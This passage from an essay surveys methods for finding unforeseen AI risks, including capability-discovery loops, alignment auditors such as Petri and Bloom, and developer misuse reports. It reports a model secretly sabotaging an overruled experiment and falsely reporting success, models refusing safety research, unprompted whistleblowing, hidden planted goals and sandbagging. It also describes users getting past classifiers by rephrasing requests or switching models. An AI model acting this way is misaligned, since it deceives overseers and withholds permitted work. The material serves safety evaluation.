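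This is a fair case for trying the method, but the experiments show only that a model can cheaply write a wide variety of tasks, not that any of those tasks would reveal a dangerous ability. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing such abilities, notes that defining a "dangerous capability" requires a threat model. Without one, an ACD archive might contain a skill useful to an attacker, and nobody would recognise its importance.

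Some abilities also need more time than ACD allows. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for giving models long, open-ended projects, because these can provide early warning of abilities that standard benchmarks miss. A model that could run a complicated cyberattack over several days could not show this in a 1,000-token reply.

### The scientist's imagination

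The main objection to ACD is that it can discover only abilities that the scientist model tests for and the grader can recognise. Running more rounds would not reveal an ability that neither model has any concept of.

The results suggest that this limitation is real. The broad categories stayed much the same when Lu and colleagues kept GPT-4o as scientist and changed the subject to Llama3-8B, but they changed a lot when the team kept GPT-4o as subject and changed the scientist to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nine of Sonnet's 46 clusters, holding about 22% of its tasks, have "quantum" in their names, with topics from quantum-inspired music to quantum-inspired storytelling. Since the subject was GPT-4o with either scientist, these clusters reflect the tasks Sonnet tends to propose more than GPT-4o's abilities.

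Lu and colleagues also ran ACD three times from different random starting points, for 500 rounds each. The tasks had a similar distribution every time, which they interpret as a stable "capability signature" of the subject. But GPT-4o was both the scientist and the subject, so the distribution could equally be characteristic of the scientist.

About 20% of proposals still passed the novelty filter at the end of the 5,000 rounds. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4o had more abilities to discover. But the filter compares each task with only five others, and its instructions let GPT-4o count a difference in difficulty as novelty. An archive can therefore keep growing without becoming more diverse. In *QD-Rec* (2026), a recommendation system with a similar AI novelty check, the archive grew throughout the run, but its diversity changed little after about 100 evaluations.

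Two other papers suggest that models are not naturally good explorers. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current AI agents explore by random sampling rather than by working out what they don't know. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), researchers gave agents up to 100 steps in simulated environments and asked them only to learn as much as they could. The open-source models explored little, and training models to complete tasks could make them explore less. If the same is true of the strongest models, more capable scientist models may not be proportionally better at finding surprises.

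Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientist models, and the very different tasks Sonnet wrote support this. Using several would widen the search, but models trained on much of the same text probably share some blind spots. Using the subject as its own scientist adds another risk, because the model could hide an ability by not writing tasks that reveal it.

The grader's knowledge also limits the search. Lu and colleagues point out that recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one. This is true of a sudoku, but much less so of a new chemical process, which may look convincing and fail in the laboratory. If a new model is more capable than every available grader, its most important successes may be the hardest to confirm.

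*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) proposes a way to guide a search without deciding in advance what counts as a discovery. It borrows from fuzzing, a technique for finding bugs by running software on huge numbers of inputs and keeping those that trigger code that has not run before. The search selects inputs by their effects, so nobody has to judge whether they are interesting. People still have to choose which effects to monitor, and there is no agreed equivalent of newly triggered code for a language model's abilities.

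### Starting from a named domain

Another approach is to give the scientist model a subject to cover. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) do this in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, using a method they call Active learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE). They had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as solving linear equations, and write 8,529 problems with solutions.

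Testing a model on every problem is expensive, so ACE chooses which capabilities to test. It maps capabilities using embeddings and assumes that a model's scores vary smoothly across the map. If a model scores 60% on two neighbouring capabilities, it will probably score about 60% on one between them. A statistical method called a Gaussian process predicts the score for each untested capability and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. ACE can then test the capability with the most uncertain prediction, or the one that would most reduce uncertainty across the map.

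The researchers tried both rules on one of OpenAI's models, using half the capabilities to make predictions about the other half. The rules improved the predictions by similar amounts, but the second reduced the estimated uncertainty faster.

This saves money but could miss an isolated ability. In a simplified case with one tested capability, no noise and a starting uncertainty of 1, a common form of the method gives the remaining uncertainty at distance d as:

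uncertainty = 1 − e^(−d²/l²)

Here l sets the distance over which a result informs predictions about nearby topics. At half that distance, the uncertainty is only 0.22, so ACE will probably test somewhere else first. If the model has an exceptional ability in the nearby untested topic, ACE will confidently predict an ordinary score. The formula also doesn't include the tested score, so with l fixed, even a startling result would not make ACE test more of the topics around it. Afkanpour and colleagues note that other rules could favour areas where the model does especially well, which would better suit a search for dangerous abilities.

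ACE's problems were easier to verify than ACD's. The researchers solved 180 of them by hand and found eight with wrong solutions. An automated check had caught seven of the eight but had also rejected 14 correct solutions. Catching seven of eight looks far better than ACD's 21%, but eight cases are very few, mathematics is one of the easiest fields to mark, and the check covered the answer key rather than a subject's answers.

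Naming the domain makes the search less open-ended but easier to inspect. A mathematician can read the 78 capabilities and notice a missing topic. ACD could in principle find something outside any domain on a developer's list, but nobody can easily tell what it has left out. ACE also depends on its scientist model to write and check the problems. The ACE paper acknowledges this and suggests using a panel of different models.

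### Newer systems

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus, et al., 2026) adapts ACD's task-writing loop to create models instead of auditing them. Its program merges existing models into new ones, tests them on tasks from a scientist model, and keeps those with good and varied skills. It also discards tasks that no model can solve. This makes sense for creating models, but an auditor would want to keep those tasks and try them on every new release, because the first success could reveal a new ability.

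In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) study why agents fail. They tested 22 combinations of models and agent software, including models as recent as GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. Their system starts from 14 tasks in 10 existing benchmarks and builds new working environments from them. Before using a test, it confirms that a known solution passes and that doing nothing fails. Another agent then looks for shortcuts and missing instructions. These checks would probably have caught some of ACD's faulty tasks.

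When an agent fails, a model proposes a cause, and ProbeAgent builds at least three new tasks that share the suspected cause but differ in other ways. For example, if an agent analyses a spreadsheet but forgets to save its report, ProbeAgent might ask the agent to search a database and save the results. ProbeAgent treats the mistake as a recurring problem with the agent if it appears in two thirds of the new tasks, and attributes it to a difficulty with the original task if it never reappears.

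ProbeAgent counts a mistake if it occurs in any of three attempts at a task, so it is good at detecting occasional faults. With three new tasks, it would classify a mistake that happens in 30% of attempts as a habit about 73% of the time. Under ACD's 60% rule, a subject that fails in 30% of attempts would usually get credit for a capability.

Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures in 347 environments and grouped them under 536 descriptions. One description covers agents that planned an action but never carried it out. Another covers agents that handed a customer over to a human and skipped the remaining steps. People accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. These findings about reliability are useful, but the search starts with benchmark tasks that the agent has already failed. It can explain those failures and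 find related ones, but it does not look for dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test.

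## AI auditors that search for harmful behaviour

A model that can do something harmful may never do it, or may do it often without being asked. For example, knowing that a model writes excellent code doesn't tell us whether it will delete a file to hide a mistake. ACD looks for what a model can do, while *PropensityBench* uses 5,874 test scenarios to measure its propensity, meaning how likely it is to take harmful actions if it has the means.

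Tendencies are harder to score than abilities. A maths problem has a right answer, but as *Toward a public science of model behavior* explains, anyone testing for a tendency has to write a rubric that defines the behaviour and have a model apply it to transcripts. Tendencies also vary with the situation, so testers have to try many. Since 2025, several groups have built AI auditors, which are models that create these situations and test how another model responds.

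### How Petri runs an audit

Anthropic released Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, as open-source software in October 2025. A person first writes a seed instruction, which describes in ordinary language a situation to test. For example, the target model might work as an assistant at a company, get a routine request to summarise some documents, and find evidence of wrongdoing deep inside them.

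A second model, the auditor, turns the seed into a conversation with the target. It writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user, and invents tools such as an email account. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so no real email goes out. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy, encouragement of delusions and other traits, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

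Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds, the scenarios from which its auditor starts. *Petri 2.0* (2026), published in January, increased the number of seeds to 181. Anthropic ran each seed with two auditors and had three judges score each transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per model. To write new seeds, its researchers brainstorm, read other safety research and look at real incidents. The auditor can find unexpected behaviour, but it starts from situations that people have thought of.

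The January version also made the tests more realistic. Anthropic rewrote many seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. These changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. As a side effect, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because they missed opportunities that were now buried in dull material.

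In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so people would see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that tests a model inside the coding software customers use, with that software's real instructions and tools.

### What people must specify first

Petri's users describe a situation, while users of Bloom, a companion tool from December 2025, describe a behaviour. A model analyses the description, then writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). An auditor plays out these scenarios, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share that score at least 7. The researchers suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is.

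Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trains investigator agents to find ordinary-looking prompts that trigger a behaviour. One of its founders explained in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that this is difficult for rare behaviours because the agent gets little feedback. If a prompt triggers a behaviour once in 100,000 replies, a sample of 1,000 will almost always contain no cases, so the agent can't tell whether its prompts are improving.

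Transluce's answer is the propensity bound, a minimum estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. A separate "proposal" model writes replies that do show the behaviour, and the program calculates how likely the subject model would have been to write them. A simple bound of this kind is:

log P(behaviour) ≥ average of log[p(y) / q(y)]

Here y is a reply from the proposal model, q(y) is the probability that the proposal model writes it, and p(y) is the probability that the subject does. The right-hand side varies between prompts even if the subject never shows the behaviour in a sample, so the agent can learn which prompts bring the subject closer to the behaviour. Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, describes using this method on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

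*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), published by Transluce in July 2026, catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour from six open-weight models. Some appear in 1% of replies to a given kind of prompt and others in almost all of them. One model answered in Russian when asked about a moral dilemma in English. Others encouraged self-harm when the prompt did not ask for it.

The rubric matters a great deal in this kind of search because the program will find whatever the rubric wrongly counts. An early judge for self-harm, for example, mistakenly counted advice to put ice on the skin. People reviewed the transcripts in several rounds and corrected each rubric until the judge consistently agreed with them.

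The table runs from fixed tests to free exploration:

| Method | What people specify | What the program chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test list | The behaviour, every scenario and the scoring | Nothing |
| Transluce's search | A behaviour and a detailed rubric | The prompts |
| Bloom | A behaviour | The scenarios and conversations |
| Petri | A situation and some general traits to score | The conversation |
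| ACD | A request for surprising tasks | The tasks and how to score them |

The middle of this order is debatable because Petri's users have to supply a situation and Bloom's don't, but Petri's users don't have to know what might go wrong in it. The two tools are also less distinct than they were. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Bloom now runs on top of Petri and writes its own scoring rubric from the description of the behaviour.

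### Behaviours nobody was looking for

In 2025, before Petri's release, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by having an auditing agent hold hundreds of conversations with it. Each conversation had a fixed length, so the auditor kept talking after it had finished its task, and the two models sometimes began expressing gratitude, awe and mystical ideas. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" state. According to its report on the model, quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2025), this happened within 50 turns in about 13% of the automated tests, including some in which the model had been given a harmful task. Anthropic had not trained for this behaviour or expected it. The behaviour may well be unforeseen in the first grade, but it is hard to call it a harm.

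Anthropic already knew that models with enough freedom sometimes report their employer to outsiders. With Petri, it unexpectedly found that they sometimes tried to do this even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used Petri to test whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research. Both refused far more often when the stated purpose was safety than when it was general research. Anthropic's own tests had missed this fault in Opus 4.5.

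*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a later search that did find sabotage. It used Petri to simulate an AI company where the model being tested had objected to an experiment on another model and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. In one of the secret cases, it disabled the planned change and reported that the run had succeeded. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did.

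Lynch and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking. They refined the scenario using a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different version might have led another model to misbehave. A model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the work in seven of those and in four of the other eight, which is too small a difference to show whether the suspicion affected its behaviour. Google DeepMind already tracks models that resist human control, so the finding is third grade at most.

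Another of their scenarios shows why reading transcripts helps. A company founder asked GPT-5.5 for help with messages to investors that hid a payment to himself. In one run, the model helped and altered the record of the payment. In another, it warned the investors without telling the founder. A rubric that covered only whether the model assisted the fraud would have missed the problem in the second run.

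### Planted flaws

To measure how much auditors miss, researchers need a model with a known flaw. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) used a model trained to pursue a hidden goal and keep it secret. An investigator agent, which could also search the training data and examine the model's internals, found the goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the same test while developing the agent, so these rates may be too optimistic. The agent that had found the bliss state discovered 7 of 10 other planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

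Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, using four training methods for each. All 56 resulting models were trained to deny the behaviour when asked. An investigator agent that could only chat with a model found the behaviour about 37% of the time. With the best extra tools, the rate was above 50%. The agent could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, so even a successful audit might include nine wrong guesses.

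Flattery was easy to find because it appeared in nearly every reply. One of the models that was harder to audit gave glowing feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent discovered this by having the model write messages that its users might send. Some of these mentioned working at Anthropic, and the model's tone changed when the agent sent them back to it.

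Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. They gave up on useful tools after a few tries or chased false alarms. Sometimes they saw the planted behaviour and dismissed it as an ordinary quirk. This last mistake is especially worrying for unforeseen risks, since nobody would have told the agent there was anything to find. Because people chose all 14 behaviours, the test can't measure how well an auditor would do with a flaw that nobody had thought of.

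Bloom did better on a simpler test. Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude models to show ten odd behaviours, and for nine of them Bloom could distinguish the instructed models from normal Claude. The tenth was self-promotion, which normal Claude showed just as much. But Bloom had a description of each behaviour, so the test shows that it can measure known behaviours, not that it can discover new ones. Bloom's best judge model also agreed fairly well with people, with a correlation of 0.86 over 40 transcripts, though the researchers had refined its instructions by studying its mistakes.

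The choice of auditor can change the result. When GPT-5 ran Bloom's conversations, it barely brought out a planted habit of growing more and more peppy, which other auditors brought out strongly. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with newer models. They gave Petri's auditor records of how the target had behaved in an earlier test of reward hacking. The average reward-hacking score rose with all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. Most of the increase remained when they gave the auditor only a summary of the earlier test instead of the records. The auditor seems to have had trouble mainly with devising the situation, much as ACD depends on what its scientist model proposes.

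Giving the auditor a real codebase, which other researchers had recommended for realism, had the opposite effect and cut one pair's score from 4.8 to 1.3. Neither kind of help had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests. A low score from Petri may therefore mean that the target behaves well or that the auditor never created the conditions for misbehaviour. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri's auditor invents a different environment each time, so repeating the audit may not show which explanation is correct.

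### Why Petri agrees with ordinary chats

Developers use scores like these as evidence that a model is safe. In its 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic called it the company's most aligned model so far on its automated audit. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the Petri and WildChat rankings of 11 models closely matched, with a rank correlation of 0.973, which raises doubts about what an overall score measures.

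The formula for n models is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two positions. With 11 models, 0.973 means that the squared differences add up to 6. Only two of the 55 pairs were in a different order. Assuming no ties, one model must therefore have been two places off and two others one place off, while the other eight were in the same position both times.

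This is surprising because Petri's scenarios are about deception, self-preservation and other serious matters, while many WildChat users just wanted a quick answer. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. The hopeful one is that models have a general safety trait, so a model that is honest about small things will also tend to be honest when the stakes are high. Outsiders could then learn something about severe risks from ordinary chats. Research on "emergent misalignment", in which teaching a model one narrow fault makes it misbehave more widely, gives this explanation some independent support. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies a case that begins with reward hacking.

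The other explanation is that everyday failures, such as making things up or agreeing to too much, also drive Petri's overall score. This is plausible because the score is an average across scenarios. In Anthropic's first results, average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that behaved perfectly in 110 of 111 scenarios and as badly as possible in the other would average 0.009 and rank as by far the safest, even if that one failure was catastrophic.

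The results also depend on the mix of tests. Anthropic itself calls the frequency of seeds that could bring out a given behaviour "largely arbitrary". Petri also scores traits unrelated to safety, such as how funny a model is. *Shallow Beliefs* used only 101 of Petri's 173 seeds and 8 of its 38 scoring dimensions to measure misalignment.

The models' ages could also explain some of the agreement. Newer models generally do better on both measures, and any two measures that improve with each generation will rank models similarly, even if they measure unrelated faults. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some of the model names in the Petri chart from the models' release dates.

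The second explanation seems more likely for now, because a severe failure can be specific to one model and one situation, as Gemini's sabotage was. Researchers could test this by comparing models of the same age and using only Petri's scores for severe behaviour. If ordinary chats still predicted the ranking, the case for a general safety trait would be much stronger.

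## What misuse reports revealed compared with earlier threat models

In a Petri audit, a model invents the user and everything the user asks for. Developers also have records of real people who used their models for fraud, spying or weapons work. They publish some of these records in misuse reports, which describe malicious users they found and banned. These reports are best read like medical case reports, which each describe one unusual patient in detail, so even a large number of them can't show how common a kind of misuse is.

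### How a case reaches the public

The most detailed collection of cases is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Some began with an automatic alarm. In May 2026, for example, a classifier blocked a request for help with a virology grant application, and staff investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. Others began with a tip. OpenAI passed on information that led Anthropic to a fake grassroots campaign in Kenya, and a group that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenaries exposed an influence operation run through a radio station in the Central African Republic.

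Investigators then look for other accounts and websites belonging to the same people. In one case, about 70 news sites looked independent but shared the same hosting, which helped Anthropic trace them to a French advertising agency.

Investigators work out who is responsible by combining technical traces with language, working hours and choice of targets. Some users also reveal who they are in their requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes workers in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to help with updates to their bosses, which exposed campaigns that nobody had linked to Russia before.

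Such evidence can be unreliable. The scammers' messages suggested that they were making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and someone reporting to a boss has a reason to exaggerate. Account records can also identify the wrong person. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity at first appeared to come from those customers.

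The last step is choosing which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picked "the most notable and novel threat activity" and that the cases are not typical. They are also a tiny fraction of its enforcement. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), compared with the 690,000 it reported for the same months a year earlier (Anthropic, 2025). These totals are a poor measure of serious misuse because they include bans for all kinds of violations and depend on how hard the company looks.

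Suppose 10,000 people use a model for scams and 100 use it for espionage. If a developer publishes five of the scams and ten of the espionage cases, espionage will look twice as common as scams, when it is actually one-hundredth as common.

### The reports up to late 2026

Anthropic published its first misuse report in March 2025, on a network that sold influence campaigns. Its August report covered extortion, employment fraud, ransomware and attacks on critical infrastructure, according to The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025). Criminals who run extortion through a coding agent often give it only a general goal, such as finding valuable data, and let it work out the steps, a practice Anthropic calls "vibe hacking". They may not understand the victim's network themselves.

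Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, described an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and had it carry out many stages of the attack, including deciding what to do next.

OpenAI has published misuse reports since early 2024. Its October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), described criminals adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. Weeks later, however, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase" in which attackers used AI-enabled malware that could change its behaviour while running.

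These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because each company mostly sees a different group of attackers. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), the company also draws on the work of Mandiant, its incident-response business, which investigates break-ins at the victims' end. Google can therefore learn about attacks that used other companies' models or none.

Google's later reports describe attackers doing steadily more with AI. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) summarised the May edition, which included the first criminal group found using a zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped develop. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covered the September edition. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense*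 (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks.

OpenAI's 2026 reports deal mostly with scams and influence operations. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that wrote comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. In August, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) reported on a fake index of national "sovereignty". The October report described a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local staff apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

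AI often mattered less to these operations than having a way to reach an audience. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, depending mainly on how popular the account was. Anthropic found that most influence operations attracted little genuine interest, and that the widest reach came through state media. This partly supports OpenAI's decision to leave persuasion out of its framework, though neither company can see everything that happens to the text after its model produces it.

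### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Anthropic's staff have also looked for patterns across many cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to compare against ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by MITRE.

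They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three parts:

risk score = threat posed by the user + help given by the model + actual or possible impact

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. If a curious beginner accidentally built a dangerous attack tool, for example, multiplying by intent would give a risk of zero. The sum still brings the case to an investigator's attention. Adding the factors is sensible for finding unforeseen risks, because the first cases will often lack something, such as a clear motive or a known victim.

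About 69% of the users used Claude to help develop attack tools or other capabilities. Only 54 users, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. These 54 averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Guru and colleagues call such movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user, but the comparison is partly circular because their scoring gives such techniques the most weight.

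A user's technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a user had was also a poor guide. The median was 16. The group behind the November espionage case got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, but some low-risk users had more than 30. The group stood out because its AI agent chained ordinary techniques together and made decisions during the attack.

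All 13,873 actions in the study fitted an existing ATT&CK category, but the catalogue had no category for an AI agent directing the whole attack. An analyst who only counted categories would have missed this. Anthropic is now discussing with MITRE how to fill the gap. A framework in which each dangerous skill is tested only separately could likewise miss what an agent can do by combining them.

The share of users with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The size of the improvement needed to explain the whole rise follows from a simple relation:

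odds in the sample = odds among all attackers × (chance of including a higher-risk user / chance of including a low-risk user)

The share of users who were higher-risk rose from 33.5% to 56.1%, which raised the odds of a user being higher-risk from 0.50 to 1.28. The entire increase could have occurred without any change in the attackers if investigators became about 2.5 times as good at catching and documenting higher-risk users relative to low-risk ones. Some of the rise is probably real, since Google saw a similar trend using evidence from victims' networks, but the exact figures describe only the accounts Anthropic studied.

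### Seven kinds of harm

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. Distillation means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

Across several of these areas, people used Claude in place of skilled staff. One person with stolen access keys attacked 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates. Anthropic concluded that investigators can no longer assume that a state is behind a sophisticated attack. It also found that AI agents were doing more of the work on their own, although people usually still chose the targets and reviewed the results. Autonomy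 did not determine how bad the damage was, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

Many users also hid a harmful project by splitting it into parts that looked harmless. Someone buying equipment for Russian defence customers asked for price quotes, supplier searches and tender documents, all ordinary office work. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that the company was telling customers the profiles were human. Investigators had to look beyond individual conversations to see the harm, as with the spam network that Clio found.

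These cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except in one distillation case. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the stronger safeguards worked, because access to Mythos is restricted and some misuse may have gone undetected. Safeguards can also lead people to switch models. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up on extracting Fable's cyber abilities and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker.

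### Biological research with an unclear purpose

Anthropic also published five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It believes no company had publicly shared such evidence from its own platform before.

The grant application that the classifier blocked in May proposed making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days and later used more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse.

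In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that Claude gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

In the third case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The project aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene, so the classifiers did not intervene. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, mostly with the stated goal of developing medicines. Claude's biological classifier let most of this work through by design, because Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known weapons.

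None of the researchers said they intended to cause harm, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended any. The same work could help people make a vaccine, a painkiller or a weapon. Even a researcher's honest account might not reveal the work's purpose. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

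Some details look suspicious, such as the involvement of a military institute or an instruction to keep a toxin's identity vague in progress reports. Evading Anthropic's regional restrictions is weaker evidence, because a scientist in a blocked country has to do this to use Claude for any project. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

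Anthropic banned the accounts in the last two cases for breaking its regional rules, so a researcher doing the same work in a supported country might have kept access. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer advanced biology capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked, because a classifier cannot reliably detect a skilled user's intent.

### What developers had foreseen

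This table compares six kinds of misuse with the developers' earlier positions.

| Kind of misuse | Earlier position | What the cases added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion run through a coding agent | OpenAI and Google DeepMind tracked cyberattacks; Anthropic banned them in its usage policy | Criminals could delegate work they did not understand | Tracked at two developers; usage policy at Anthropic |
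| Largely automated espionage | As above | The danger came from how an agent combined ordinary techniques | As above, but partly unforeseen in form |
| Surveillance of dissidents | Anthropic's usage policy banned it; no framework tracked it | AI replaced engineers and teams of analysts | Foreseen but handled by usage policy |
| Drone and missile software | Anthropic's usage policy banned weapons design; no framework tracked it | Small teams used AI as their programmers | Foreseen but handled by usage policy |
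| Biological research by trained scientists | All three developers tracked biological weapons; Anthropic's main worked example was a novice | The users were skilled and their purpose was unclear | Tracked but unforeseen in form |
| Copying a model by querying it | OpenAI had warned about it since early 2025; no framework tracked it | Companies also passed their own customers' requests to Claude | Foreseen outside the frameworks; partly unforeseen in form |

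Surveillance is probably the most serious omission from earlier threat models. One consultant used Claude to build an interception system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the consultant's request, the part that writes reports on individuals did not require a warrant. The system runs on local models, so banning the account did not stop it. In China, a religious affairs unit that once needed many teams of analysts was producing thousands of investigations a month from a single office.

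Anthropic's framework tracks AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. In these surveillance cases, AI was replacing other scarce workers, the people who read, listen and write reports. Repression has always required large numbers of them, and a government that needs fewer can watch more of its citizens.

Claude refused some of the surveillance requests, but not consistently. In one Chinese case, it declined at first but produced guidance naming ten private citizens to target for "control" after the user rephrased the request. A refusal also may not stop the operation. OpenAI found that after ChatGPT declined to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the user's later reports suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead without its help.

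The people in the weapons cases also had hardware and some expertise but needed programmers. Anthropic described a group in Yemen that used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team for guided weapons. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Russian freelancers worked on software for drones that could choose and attack targets without human approval. Anthropic's experts had left nuclear weapons out of their analysis partly because materials are hard to obtain. Parts for small drones are much easier to buy, so software may be a larger share of what holds their builders back. Anthropic has since added classifiers and tests for this kind of work.

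Distillation is a different kind of problem because the users wanted the model's general abilities, not help with a particular crime. Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories. It counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in the largest campaign, which it attributed to Alibaba. Google calls distillation intellectual property theft through legitimate access, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026).

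Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, but it also makes a safety argument. Its researchers found that a copy can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the copied answers contain little about those subjects, while the original's safeguards do not carry over. Copying could therefore lead to harms that frameworks already track, and testing Claude with its safeguards in place would not reveal this risk.

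Some companies secretly sent their own customers' requests to Claude, which may be the least expected form of misuse in the report. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, did this with almost 300,000 requests over ten days and showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Some customers unknowingly exposed confidential data to a foreign company as a result. This misuse does not meet the first grade of "unforeseen" because nobody has shown that outsiders had never described it.

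### Missing details or missing areas

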